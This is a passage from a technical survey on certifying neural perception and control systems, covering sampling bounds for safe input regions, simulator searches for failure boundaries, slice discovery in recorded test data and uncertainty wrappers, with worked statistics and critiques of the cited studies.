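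The stated 99.9% confidence seems to apply to each box separately. Marzari and colleagues report a total of under 1.5 million fresh points for 1,024 candidate boxes, which matches 1,379 points per box with no adjustment for the number of boxes. If all the candidates fell just short of the limit, about one would still be expected to pass. The program also skips the fresh sample when a box already contains enough training points, even though the tree used those points to place the cuts. An engineer could fix both problems with little extra computation by always drawing fresh points and using about twice as many per box.

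RF-ProVe's coverage theorem also has a condition that the experiments are far from meeting. The theorem requires enough training points to put at least n in every cell of a fine grid. With five cuts per tree, the grid has 32 steps along each input, so the eight-input controller would need more than 10¹⁵ points instead of the 20,000 used. As with ε-ProVe, the evidence for coverage is therefore the measured figure rather than the theorem.

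Marzari and colleagues tested RF-ProVe on artificial problems with up to 30 inputs but not on images, where they consider such boxes less meaningful for safety analysis. For a perception model, an engineer would sample scene parameters instead of pixels. To test the runway detector for visibilities of 4 to 6 km and sun angles of 30° to 40°, the engineer could draw 1,379 random pairs, render a picture for each and run the full-sized detector. The result would apply to rendered pictures and might not hold for camera pictures. An attacker may also look for the 0.5% of the box where the detector fails, as a later section discusses.

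### Training on the unsafe regions

An engineer can also use a map of unsafe regions to find where a network needs more training. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) do this in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* for a safety certificate, a small network that gives each state of a system a number. The states with a number of zero or less are meant to form a region that the system never leaves under a fixed backup controller. The certificate works only if every state in the region is safe and the next state is also in the region.

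The usual way to find violations is to start from a state and follow the network's gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest. This finds single points near that state and can miss failing regions elsewhere. Clement and colleagues instead use trees like those in RF-ProVe to find boxes where the conditions fail, draw training examples from these boxes, and retrain. Once the search finds no more violations, a verifier checks the finished certificate.

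Sampling errors do little harm here. The program checks every example before training on it, so an impure box only wastes some samples. If the map misses a violation, the verifier should catch it at the end. The final certificate is therefore proven, but only for a simplified model of the system's motion.

For a simulated robot arm with six state variables, the certified region contained 70% of the states from which the arm actually stays safe, compared with 49% for the gradient method. The average time fell from 7,955 to 1,732 seconds. Training on the boxes produced a certificate for the arm in about 2,100 rounds, while training on states drawn uniformly at random produced none within 5,000. For the cart and pole, the certified region was slightly smaller than with the gradient method (45.0% compared with 45.9%), because boxes fit its curved border poorly. These figures are averages over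 three runs, and most of the certificates have only 64 hidden nodes.

Retraining on failures can also break behaviour that was already correct. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes a baseline that retrains the controller on failing regions found by a verifier, along with safe examples from the original controller to limit unintended changes. The baseline repeats retraining and verification until a proof succeeds. Another baseline adds a small patch network for each unsafe region, but the verifier could not handle the patched design, so the repair was not certified. Both baselines change the controller's weights or design, so the old map of safe and unsafe regions no longer applies.

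### Weighting regions by how often they occur

An engineer can also apply the purity bound to points drawn from the operating distribution instead of evenly spread ones. The bound then gives an upper limit on the share of real inputs that fail, which is often the more useful figure. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testers waste effort on failures that almost never occur in use and should look first for those that are likely to occur.

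When the distribution is known, proven regions can be weighted in the same way. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution, as sensor noise often does, so the probability of a suitably aligned box is easy to calculate. The program uses random samples to choose where to split boxes, and a verifier checks whether each box is safe or unsafe. The program always splits the most probable undecided box next. If the safe boxes have a total probability of 90% and the unsafe ones 4%, the probability that the property holds is between 90% and 96%.

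For road or flight scenes, nobody knows the distribution exactly, and the true labels are also incomplete. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, therefore estimate both. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate each cell's failure rate λᵢ and its share of operation wᵢ, and add up the products:

λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ

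The runway detector is an example with three large cells. Suppose the sun is within 10° of the camera's line of sight in 5% of approaches. These approaches fall in the strip that was undecided for lack of flights.

| Cell | Share of approaches | Miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 85% | 0.1% | 0.085% |
| Poor visibility | 10% | 9.1% | 0.91% |
| Sun in view | 5% | unknown | 0% to 5% |

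The first two cells contribute 0.995 percentage points to the overall miss rate. Approaches with the sun in view make up a twentieth of operation, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.995% to 5.995%. To stay within the operator's limit of 1%, the detector could miss the runway on at most 0.1% of these approaches. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 2,995 of them without a miss, so a small cell can require most of the testing.

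The shares are uncertain too. Suppose the share of approaches in poor visibility is 10%, give or take 2 percentage points, and the miss rate there is 9.1%, give or take 1 point. The first uncertainty changes the overall rate by about 0.18 points and the second by 0.10, so better weather records would help more than further flights in fog. Zhao and colleagues combine such errors as if they were all independent, which they admit is hard to justify. Errors in the shares can't be fully independent, because the shares have to add up to 100%.

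Their own cells are much smaller, so that each should contain inputs with only one true label. In their main example, the inputs are points in a square. The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so the 62,500 cells have sides of 0.004. A cell that contains recorded points takes its label from them. An empty cell takes the label the network most often gives to random points in it. If a cell contains points with different labels, its failure rate counts as 100%.

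| Data | Error on test points | Cell estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

The empty cells suggest another explanation for the low cell estimates, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the networks' robustness. In an empty cell, the network's own vote sets the label, so if the network is wrong throughout the cell, the wrong label counts as correct and the estimated failure rate is zero. This fits the table, where the gap between the two columns is widest for sparse data and narrowest for dense data. If the test points are representative of operation, as the method assumes its data are, the error rate on them estimates the same quantity without this bias.

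The published confidence limits also need checking. For the main example, the paper gives a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence. Its formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which gives about 0.88%. Either the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations, or the upper limit is far too low.

The input space of an image classifier has far too many cells to test them all. Zhao and colleagues compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, divide that smaller space into cells and test only the most frequent ones. For handwritten digits, testing 170,000 cells at 0.43 seconds each comes to about 20 hours of computing. The estimated failure rate was 3.7% for digits, compared with 2.4% on ordinary test pictures, and 23.4% for small colour photographs, compared with 8.5%. The estimates are higher than the test errors because the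 method adds random noise to the pictures, and both networks handle noise badly. Real changes in lighting or weather do not look like evenly distributed pixel noise, so the estimates may not match failure rates in real operation.

Choosing the most frequent cells also leaves out the rare conditions where perception models tend to do worst. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, instead sample the neighbourhoods of recorded pictures at random and weight each result by its estimated share of operation. The sample can then include rare conditions if they were recorded. They calculate the confidence limit from sampling error alone, assuming that errors in the estimated shares and failure rates are negligible. If the recordings contain too little fog, the estimated failure rate will be too low, and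 the margin of error won't reflect this.

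## Searching a simulator for the boundary of failure

The sampling bound in the previous section needs 1,379 tests for one box of conditions. That takes little time if each test runs the network on one picture, but if each test simulates a whole drive and takes five minutes, one box takes nearly five days. The methods below try to use fewer simulations by choosing each test based on earlier results. They treat the network as a black box. A program sets the scene parameters, runs the simulator and records whether the system passed or failed.

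These methods look for the boundary between passing and failing conditions, because tests far from it add little information about where it lies. Suppose the runway detector fails below some visibility between 0 and 10 km and works above it. Finding that threshold to within 10 m takes about 1,000 evenly spaced tests. A program could instead test the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeat, which takes ten tests. But this assumes there is only one threshold. If the detector fails below 4 km and also between 7 and 7.2 km, it passes the first test at 5 km, so the program searches only below 5 km and never finds the second failing region.

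With several parameters, the boundary is a curve or a surface and simple halving no longer works.

### Evolutionary search with a decision tree

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of test scenarios. In each round it simulates them, scores how close each came to failing, and creates new scenarios by mixing and randomly altering those that came closest. It returns individual failures rather than regions, and it can get stuck in one part of a large input space. *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2018) addresses both problems by adding a decision tree.

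The system tested was an automated emergency braking system, in which a camera component determines whether an object ahead is a pedestrian. Each scenario has nine parameters. Four take values from fixed lists: precipitation, fog, road shape and visibility. The other five are the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position (two coordinates). The lists allow 11,242 combinations. Simulating each combination once, with a single setting of the other five parameters, would take more than nine days at 1.2 minutes per simulation.

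The method repeats four steps until the time runs out:

1. Run the evolutionary search for several rounds and label each simulated scenario as a failure or a pass.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the label from the nine parameters.
3. Pick out the paths through the tree where failures are concentrated. As in RF-ProVe, each path describes a box, such as "curved road, visibility below 100 m, car faster than 60 km/h".
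4. Continue the evolutionary search inside those boxes.

The search with the tree found 78% more distinct failures than an evolutionary search without it. Three engineers at IEE, the company that worked with the researchers, said the boxes were easy to understand and helped them debug the system and identify hardware changes.

The boxes come with no guarantee about purity or coverage. The tree learns only from scenarios the search has simulated, and in each round the search returns to where the tree found failures. A failing region that the early rounds missed may therefore stay outside every box.

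The boxes also depend on the definition of failure. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues count a scenario as a failure if the pedestrian comes within 50 cm of the car's field of view, the system is more than 50% certain that it sees a pedestrian, and the car hits them at over 30 km/h. Their boxes therefore describe conditions in which braking fails even though the camera component has recognised the pedestrian. An engineer could use the same search to map perception failures, but would have to look for low certainty instead.

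### Two populations and a probabilistic boundary

Two simulations of the same scenario can end differently. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) point out that the driving simulator CARLA moves its pedestrians at random, and that small changes in one network's output can cause large changes in the networks that use it. They therefore call a region unsafe when its share of failures exceeds a threshold, which they set at 10%. An earlier program, DeepJanus, returns pairs of similar inputs, one that passes and one that fails. Sharifi and colleagues object that such a pair can also occur around an isolated failure in a mostly safe region.

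The MLCSHE method generates the obstacle detector's outputs instead of running the detector, passes them to the rest of the driving system and simulates the result. Seven parameters describe the scenario, including the road, the weather and the density of pedestrians. Up to two detected obstacles add 11 parameters each: a label, a start and an end time, and the corners of the obstacle's box in the image at both times. That makes 29 in total.

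The boundary doesn't depend on one detector's weights, so it remains usable after retraining. The program may also generate outputs that no real detector would produce. Sharifi and colleagues reply that these do no harm because they never occur in use, although they take up simulations.

MLCSHE splits the problem between a population of scenarios and a population of detector behaviours, and works as follows:

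1. Combine scenarios with behaviours and simulate each pair.
2. Score every pair by its estimated distance to the boundary.
3. Give each scenario and each behaviour the best score of any pair it belonged to.
4. From each population, keep the best member and up to two random ones that differ clearly from it and from each other. In the next round, the members of the other population are paired with these.
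5. Breed new members in both populations, and repeat.

For the score, the program takes all the simulated pairs within a fixed distance of the pair in question and calculates the share that failed, with a confidence interval from L to U. If p is the threshold, the score is

max(|U − p|, |L − p|) / max(p, 1 − p),

and a low score means that the pair is close to the boundary. For example, let p be 5%. If 10% of the nearby simulations failed, give or take 5 percentage points, the score is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11. If 50% failed, give or take 10 points, it is 0.55/0.95, or about 0.58. A pair with few simulations nearby has a wide interval and a poor score, even if it lies exactly on the boundary.

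Sharifi and colleagues tried this on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in CARLA. A run failed if the car came within 1.5 m of the vehicle in front. Each search ran 1,300 simulations of about five minutes each, two at a time, which took two and a half days. The baselines were random search and a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search with a single population. The table gives the number of clearly different pairs that each method found below a given score, averaged over ten searches. The second column follows from the formula, assuming 95% intervals.

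| Score below | Simulations needed nearby | MLCSHE | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 4,260 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | about 470 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | about 165 | 19.4 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | about 35 | 57.5 | 18.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 13 | 82.0 | 26.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 101.6 | 29.8 | 17.0 |

No method could have reached a score of 0.01 with 1,300 simulations. A score below 0.03 requires more than a third of the simulations to be close together, which favours the genetic algorithm because it concentrates its simulations in a few places. Random search probably does badly partly because its simulations are too far apart to produce narrow intervals, whether or not they are near the boundary.

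The last two rows use too lenient a limit. If a pair has 13 simulations nearby and none of them failed, the interval runs from 0% to 23% and the score is 0.14, so the pair counts as close to the boundary under the 0.15 limit. This can't happen at 0.10 or below, so the rows with those limits are better evidence. At 0.10, MLCSHE found three times as many pairs as the genetic algorithm. At 0.05, it found twice as many. Sharifi and colleagues call that difference significant, but its p-value of 0.049 is above their own significance threshold of 0.01.

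MLCSHE returns a set of points near the boundary, which an engineer still has to turn into a region. It doesn't guarantee that it has found every part of the boundary. Its confidence intervals are approximate because they are computed as if the nearby simulations were independent random draws, when the search chose them.

### A surrogate that chooses the next test

Another approach is to fit a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the simulator's result from the scene parameters. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. The process treats nearby points as having similar results, so its uncertainty is low near tested points and grows with distance from them.

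The surrogate's prediction f̂ is a failure probability between 0 and 1, and the boundary runs where f̂ = 0.5. In each round, the program chooses three tests by different rules, simulates them and fits the surrogate again:

- **Exploration** picks the point where the uncertainty σ is greatest.
- **Boundary refinement** picks the point where f̂(1 − f̂) + 0.1σ is greatest. The product is 0.25 on the boundary and only 0.09 where f̂ is 0.9.
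- **Failure sampling** picks a random point from the region where the surrogate predicts failure, favouring conditions that are common in operation.

The first two rules also favour common conditions in the early rounds. This preference fades, so the search gradually spreads over the whole input space.

Moss and colleagues applied the method to a prototype runway detector from the company Xwing, using pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane. They varied two scene parameters, the angle of descent (from 1° to 7°) and the distance to the runway (from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles). A run counted as a failure if the detector missed the runway. After 333 rounds, or 999 simulations, the program had found 571 failures in several separate regions. Sampling from the assumed operating distribution would have found about six.

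The program estimates how often the detector fails in operation by evaluating the surrogate on a grid of 250,000 points and weighting each by how common it is. The estimated failure rate was 0.58%, and it had settled after just over 400 simulations. This estimate is correct only if the surrogate is right about the untested points, which the method doesn't guarantee. When the paper appeared, Xwing was using the method to supplement its case for certifying an autonomous cargo aircraft in the United States.

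Moss and colleagues could compare their estimates with the true answer on artificial problems, one of which has a failing region shaped like the runway detector's. When they placed the 999 tests for that problem on an even grid, the surrogate was correct over 99.3% of the area, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by 58%. Common conditions fill only a small part of the area, so a small mistake there can cause a large error in the probability. When they chose the tests with the three rules instead, that error was 0.7%.

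Another artificial problem has two separate failing squares. Moss and colleagues allowed 90 tests and switched rules off to see what each contributed.

| Rules used | Share of tests that failed | Error in failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Failure sampling only | 70.7% | 21.7% |
| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% |

Boundary refinement alone tends to trace the edge of one square and miss the other. Exploration alone was almost as accurate as all three rules together, and the averages cover only five runs. The clearest benefit of combining the rules is that it gives engineers more failures to study.

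The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests. Moss and colleagues expect the method to extend to more parameters, such as weather and time of day, but their experiments use at most two. Like Sharifi and colleagues, they compared their method only with simpler baselines, so the two studies don't show which method would need fewer simulations on the same problem.

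### Camera faults on a taxiing aircraft

NASA researchers used a similar method to study equipment faults. Their program, SYSAI, builds its surrogate from regression trees and gives priority to tests near the boundary. It then fits simple shapes, such as ellipses or rectangles, to the regions it finds. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, applies SYSAI to a system that uses a camera on the wing to steer a taxiing aircraft along the runway's centre line. In their time-of-day tests, a run succeeded if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet (12 m) of the line. He and colleagues say the surrogate needs few runs, but they give no total. Each run takes about three minutes because the simulation works in real time.

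One map covers the camera's brightness and contrast settings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Overexposed pictures made the network perform badly, and in most failed runs the aircraft veered off the left side of the runway. The boundary is curved, so separate limits on brightness and contrast would not describe it well. The paper by He and colleagues shows the boundary as a heat map and gives no numerical limits.

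For another map, they simulated dirt on the lens by placing a black square, 10 pixels wide, at different positions in the picture. The square made little difference in most places but caused large deviations near the horizon and near the aircraft's front wheel. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann repeated this with a second network, which performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt.

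The time of day gave the clearest threshold. The network had learned from pictures taken at 9 a.m., and its success rate stayed high until about 1 p.m. It then fell sharply because the wing cast a shadow on the runway. He and Schumann say the drop comes after 2 p.m. and propose allowing the system to operate from 9 a.m. to 2:30 p.m. Either way, this window includes at least half an hour after the drop.

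One run in the brightness and contrast study failed because the engine ran out of fuel and the aircraft never moved. If nobody removes such a run, the surrogate will treat the camera settings used in it as unsafe. An engineer therefore has to check why a run failed before using it to draw a boundary.

### How far a simulated boundary applies

Simulators leave things out. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues allowed only one pedestrian, who walks in a straight line, because experts advised them to keep the scenarios simple. Their boxes therefore say nothing about a child who stops halfway across the road. The centre-line network learned from X-Plane pictures as well as being tested on them, so the NASA studies don't show how it would perform with a real camera. (Learned image decoders, covered in an earlier section, have a similar problem.)

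Ben Abdessalem and colleagues defend simulation as a complement to road tests, which are too slow and expensive to repeat after every software change. Moss and colleagues suggest checking the simulator by flying a sample of the tested conditions and comparing the detector's outputs in flight and in simulation. Conditions near the predicted boundary would be the most informative, since a small error in the simulator could change the result there. But pilots can't safely fly dangerous approaches, so the simulator would remain unchecked for them, even though they are a main reason for using one.

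The failure probability also depends on the operating distribution, as with the foggier airport in the first section. Moss and colleagues assume that the angle of descent averages 3° with a standard deviation of 0.5°. If a detector failed on every approach steeper than 4.5° and on no others, it would fail on 0.13% of approaches. If the true standard deviation were 0.75°, the same detector would fail on 2.3%, about 17 times as many. Moss and colleagues recommend learning the distribution from recorded flights.

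### Failures between the tests

Even with a perfect simulator, a search could miss small failing regions. Spreading 999 tests evenly over the two runway parameters would leave neighbouring tests about 0.19° and 230 m apart, and a smaller failing region could fit between them. Bayesian safety validation concentrates its tests in some areas, which leaves wider gaps elsewhere. With 29 parameters, testing every combination of just two values per parameter would take 537 million simulations, and MLCSHE was limited to 1,300.

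A surrogate doesn't reveal such a region. If all the tests around a gap passed, the Gaussian process predicts a pass inside it too. The uncertainty it reports depends on how far away the tests are, and is calculated on the assumption that results change gradually between them. A failure that appears abruptly, such as one caused by a shadow that falls on the runway only at certain sun angles, can violate that assumption.

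The search methods try to avoid overlooking large failing regions. Exploration would eventually test every part of the input space, but the growing computation stops it long before then. MLCSHE keeps scenarios that differ from one another so that its search doesn't settle in one place. These measures make such misses less likely, but they give no upper bound on the size of what a search has missed.

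An engineer can get such a limit by drawing fresh points at random from the region the finished map marks as safe and simulating them. By the bound in the previous section, if all of 688 points pass, at most 1% of that region's volume fails, with 99.9% confidence. At three minutes each, the simulations take about 34 hours. As with RF-ProVe, the points used to draw the map can't replace this sample. If a fresh point fails, the engineer can restart the search from there to find how far the failing region extends.

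## Finding failing groups in recorded data

Recorded test pictures come from a real camera, so they are more realistic than a simulator's imitations. But they show only the conditions that occurred during recording, while a simulator can produce almost any condition an engineer asks for. With recorded pictures, the engineer has to find the groups on which the network does badly. Researchers call such a group a slice if its pictures share a feature that someone can describe, such as "pedestrians in dark clothing at night".

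### Searching combinations of attributes

Some test sets come with metadata that labels attributes such as the weather, the time of day or the size of an object. A program can calculate the network's error rate on the pictures that match each combination of attributes.

The number of possible groups grows quickly as attributes and conditions are added. Nine yes-or-no attributes give 18 groups with one condition and 144 with two. Thirty attributes give 34,280 groups with up to three conditions, and many of them contain only a few pictures. *AutoSlicer* (2022) therefore sets a minimum group size. This also saves computation, because adding a condition never makes a group larger, so the search can skip all subgroups of a group that is already too small.

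A small group can have a high error rate by chance. Suppose a network gets 5% of all pictures wrong, and 3 of the 20 pictures in one group. The group's error rate is 15%, three times the average, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%, so the true rate could well be 5%. At that rate, 20 pictures will produce three or more errors about 7.5% of the time. An engineer who checks 1,000 such groups should expect about 75 of them to show an error rate of 15% or more, even if the true rate in every group is 5%.

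The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted probability of a false alarm by the number of groups. With 1,000 groups, testing each one at the 0.005% level keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The table shows how many errors a group needs to be flagged at that level when the average error rate is 5%.

| Pictures in the group | Errors needed, one group | Errors needed, 1,000 groups |
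|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 (20%) | 7 (35%) |
| 200 | 16 (8%) | 25 (12.5%) |

The correction makes small groups very hard to find. If the network's true failure rate in a condition is 20%, a group of 20 pictures will contain at least seven errors only about 9% of the time. *FreaAI* (2021) counts the preference for larger groups as an advantage, because small ones are more often artefacts of overfitting. This is less reassuring for a safety engineer, because a rare condition can also be dangerous.

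The statistical toolbox *meval* (2025) uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, which gives the same protection against false alarms as Bonferroni and sometimes finds more groups, never fewer. It sorts the groups by p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the group were no different from average. With m groups, it compares the smallest p-value with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, flagging groups until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

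An engineer can also accept some false alarms and limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported groups. *SubROC* (2025) does this with the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which remains valid when groups overlap, as groups defined by combinations of attributes usually do. Slice Finder, the program in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), starts with a permitted amount of error, uses some on each test and regains some with each discovery. The engineer therefore doesn't have to fix the number of tests in advance.

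These corrections don't help if someone looks at all the results, picks the worst groups and corrects only for those. *SubROC* avoids this by searching one half of the data and testing the groups it finds on the other half. The correction then has to cover only the groups tested, but each test uses only about half of the group's examples.

### Weak slices in driving data

Driving recordings rarely have detailed metadata. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to generate it. The attributes come from descriptions of the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is declared fit to operate. For pedestrians, they include age, clothing colour and how much of the person is hidden. CLIP labels a cropped picture of each pedestrian.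 The search program SliceLine then ranks groups of pedestrians who share one or two attributes by the vision model's error rate on the group and the group's size.

CLIP makes mistakes, which can hide a weakness by mixing other pictures into the slice. Let a be the network's error rate on pictures that CLIP gives a certain label, and b its error rate on the rest. Let p be the share of the first set that really has the attribute, and q the share of the second set that really lacks it. If the network's errors don't depend on whether CLIP labelled a picture correctly, the true error rate for pictures with the attribute is

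(aq − b(1 − p)) / (p + q − 1).

For example, suppose CLIP is correct on 60% of the pictures it labels "hat" and 99% of those it labels "no hat", and the network fails on 31.2% of the pictures labeled "hat" and 3.47% of those labeled "no hat". After correcting for CLIP's mistakes, the network's error rate for people in hats is 50%. When CLIP's accuracies on the two labels, p and q, add up to nearly 1, the label carries almost no information and the program discards the slice.

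Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the correction on 202,599 portraits that people had already labelled. The network was supposed to recognise a person in each, but it often classified people in hats as "artifact". For women in hats, the correction raised the estimated error rate from 38% to 61%, closer to the true rate of 69%. For beardless people in hats, it raised the estimate from 33% to 69%, well above the true rate of 51%. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error rate is safer than underestimating it. The seven highest-ranked slices all involve hats, so they amount to a single finding.

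They then examined three published networks, two for road scenes and one for railways. The averages in the table are calculated from the differences they report.

| Recordings | Average error | Largest of the top five slices | Worst of the top five slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k, road | 5.7% | 12.6% error, 34% of pedestrians | 22.1% error, 14% of pedestrians |
| Cityscapes, road | 1.5% | 5.9% error, 13% of pedestrians | 10.5% error, 9% of pedestrians |
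| RailSem19, rail | 54% or 64% | 86.6% error, 25% of pedestrians | 100% error, 8% of pedestrians |

Hidden body parts, skin colour and clothing colour recur in the weak slices of the road networks, and age recurs in those of the rail network. The rail results are the least certain. Their two slices imply different averages, possibly because the correction gave the worst slice an error rate of 110%, which the paper shows as 100%. CLIP's label "young" was also right for only about 42% of the rail pedestrians in a hand check of 60.

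The study also left out pedestrians who take up few pixels, because neither CLIP nor people can label them reliably. The slices therefore don't cover most distant pedestrians, whom Gannamaneni and colleagues consider less relevant to braking.

### Grouping the pictures first

An attribute search can only find weaknesses that involve attributes on its list. Slice discovery methods group the pictures first and look for a description afterwards. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, set the pattern with three steps:

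1. **Embed.** CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that pictures with similar content lie close together. Text goes into the same space, so a photograph of fog lies near the word "fog".
2. **Slice.** Domino fits a statistical model in which each slice is a cloud of embeddings with its own centre and spread. Each slice also has its own typical true label and typical network output.
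3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the difference from a list of thousands.

In the second step, a picture with embedding z, true label y and network output ŷ belongs to slice j in proportion to

P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ.

If γ is 0, Domino groups the pictures by similarity alone. A larger γ favours slices in which the network makes the same kind of mistake. For the runway detector, one slice might contain foggy pictures with the true label "runway" and the output "no runway". The subtraction in the third step keeps Domino from describing this slice as "runway", which would be true but would not distinguish it from other pictures of runways.

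Nobody knows all the weak slices of a real network, so Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their method, Domino, on slices they had created. They built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. In some, the slice was rare in the training data or had many wrong labels, and in others the right answer was correlated with an irrelevant feature. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

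For photographs, the tool's first-choice description named the planted slice in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. The right name was among its top ten descriptions in 49% to 57% of cases. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool can create a false sense of security, because the network may also be failing on slices the tool doesn't find.

### Newer methods and their mistakes

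The usual score for these methods is precision at 10, the share of a found slice's ten strongest members that belong to the planted slice. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) raised this score on Domino's benchmark with a method called MCSD. MCSD links each picture to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, then chooses a set of limited size that has both high error and many links between its members. It needs only a measure of error for each picture, so it also works for object detectors, but someone still has to work out what the pictures have in common.

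*GH-ESD* (Wei Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from descriptions instead. A language model proposes conditions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and a second model scores how well each object fits them. GH-ESD keeps a condition if errors become more common as the score rises. For a benchmark, three researchers defined 21 failure groups for object detectors in about 12,000 pictures, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking the members of each group. Wei Zhang and colleagues replaced all errors outside these groups with correct answers, which probably makes the groups easier to find than in ordinary recordings.

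CB-SLICE, by Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), works on concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict readable concepts and then compute the label from those alone. It groups misclassified pictures by their pattern of predicted and true concepts. In one group, the network mistook land birds for waterbirds because it wrongly detected "medium size", a feature found mostly in waterbirds. The explanation comes from the concept values the network used to compute the label, but the method needs concept labels for the training data and can't be applied to an ordinary detector.

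| Method | Test | Precision at 10 | Rival on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | Domino's benchmark, three slice types | 47–61% | Domino, 36–53% |
| GH-ESD | Object detection, 21 planted groups | 73% | HiBug2, 63% |
| CB-SLICE | Four image collections, two planted groups each | 78–100% | Domino, 41–86% |

Scores from different papers are not comparable. On a collection of bird photographs, Domino scores 100% in the GH-ESD paper and 53% to 72% in the CB-SLICE paper, which used a different selection of test pictures.

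Precision at 10 also covers only the ten strongest pictures in a slice. For one bird classifier, 72% of Domino's top ten belonged to the planted group, but only 17% of the whole slice did, so an error rate calculated over that slice would mostly reflect pictures outside the group. For CB-SLICE, the figures were 78% of the top ten and 70% of the whole slice.

Descriptions are often wrong too. *HiBug2* (2025) cites "a photo of setup by banana" as a description produced by a method that clusters first. HiBug2 instead assigns tags to the pictures and searches combinations of tags. On the object-detection benchmark, it returned 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched a planted group. GH-ESD returned 102, of which 74% matched, so about a quarter of its descriptions were wrong by this measure. The language model that judged the matches is also the one GH-ESD uses to propose conditions, so it may have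 favoured GH-ESD's wording. Konforti and colleagues also report a case in which Domino described a group of misclassified women as "man".

An engineer should therefore treat a description as a guess, collect other pictures that match it, and measure the error rate on those. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested people's guesses about slices in this way. Guesses based on Domino's slices were right more often than those based on a simple baseline, but each method had only about 40 to 50 guesses.

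Even when a slice is correct, its error rate is measured on the same data used to find it. A map of safe regions needs an upper limit on that rate, calculated from separate data.

### Upper bounds from an uncertainty wrapper

Kläs and Sembach proposed uncertainty wrappers in 2019 to provide such a limit. A wrapper treats the network as a black box and divides the conditions of use into regions, each with its own bound. As *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes, an engineer builds it as follows:

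1. Record factors that affect the quality of the input, such as rain, darkness or object size, along with whether the network was right.
2. Train a decision tree to separate conditions with many errors from conditions with few. Each leaf, the end of a path through the tree, is a region.
3. Run the network on separate data that represent the intended use, and count the errors in each leaf.
4. Calculate an upper bound on each leaf's error rate at a chosen confidence level.

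The Clopper–Pearson method is a standard way to calculate the bound. For a leaf with k errors in n pictures and a confidence level C, the bound is the error rate u at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability 1 − C:

Σ (n choose i) uⁱ(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − C, summed over i from 0 to k.

When there are no errors, this reduces to (1 − u)ⁿ = 1 − C, the clean-sample bound from the section on random sampling. Suppose a leaf for the runway detector covers pictures taken with visibility above 4 km and the sun behind the aircraft, and the detector misses the runway in 2 of 200 of them. The observed error rate is 1%, but the upper bound at 99.9% confidence is 5.5%.

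| Pictures in the leaf | Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 1.9% |

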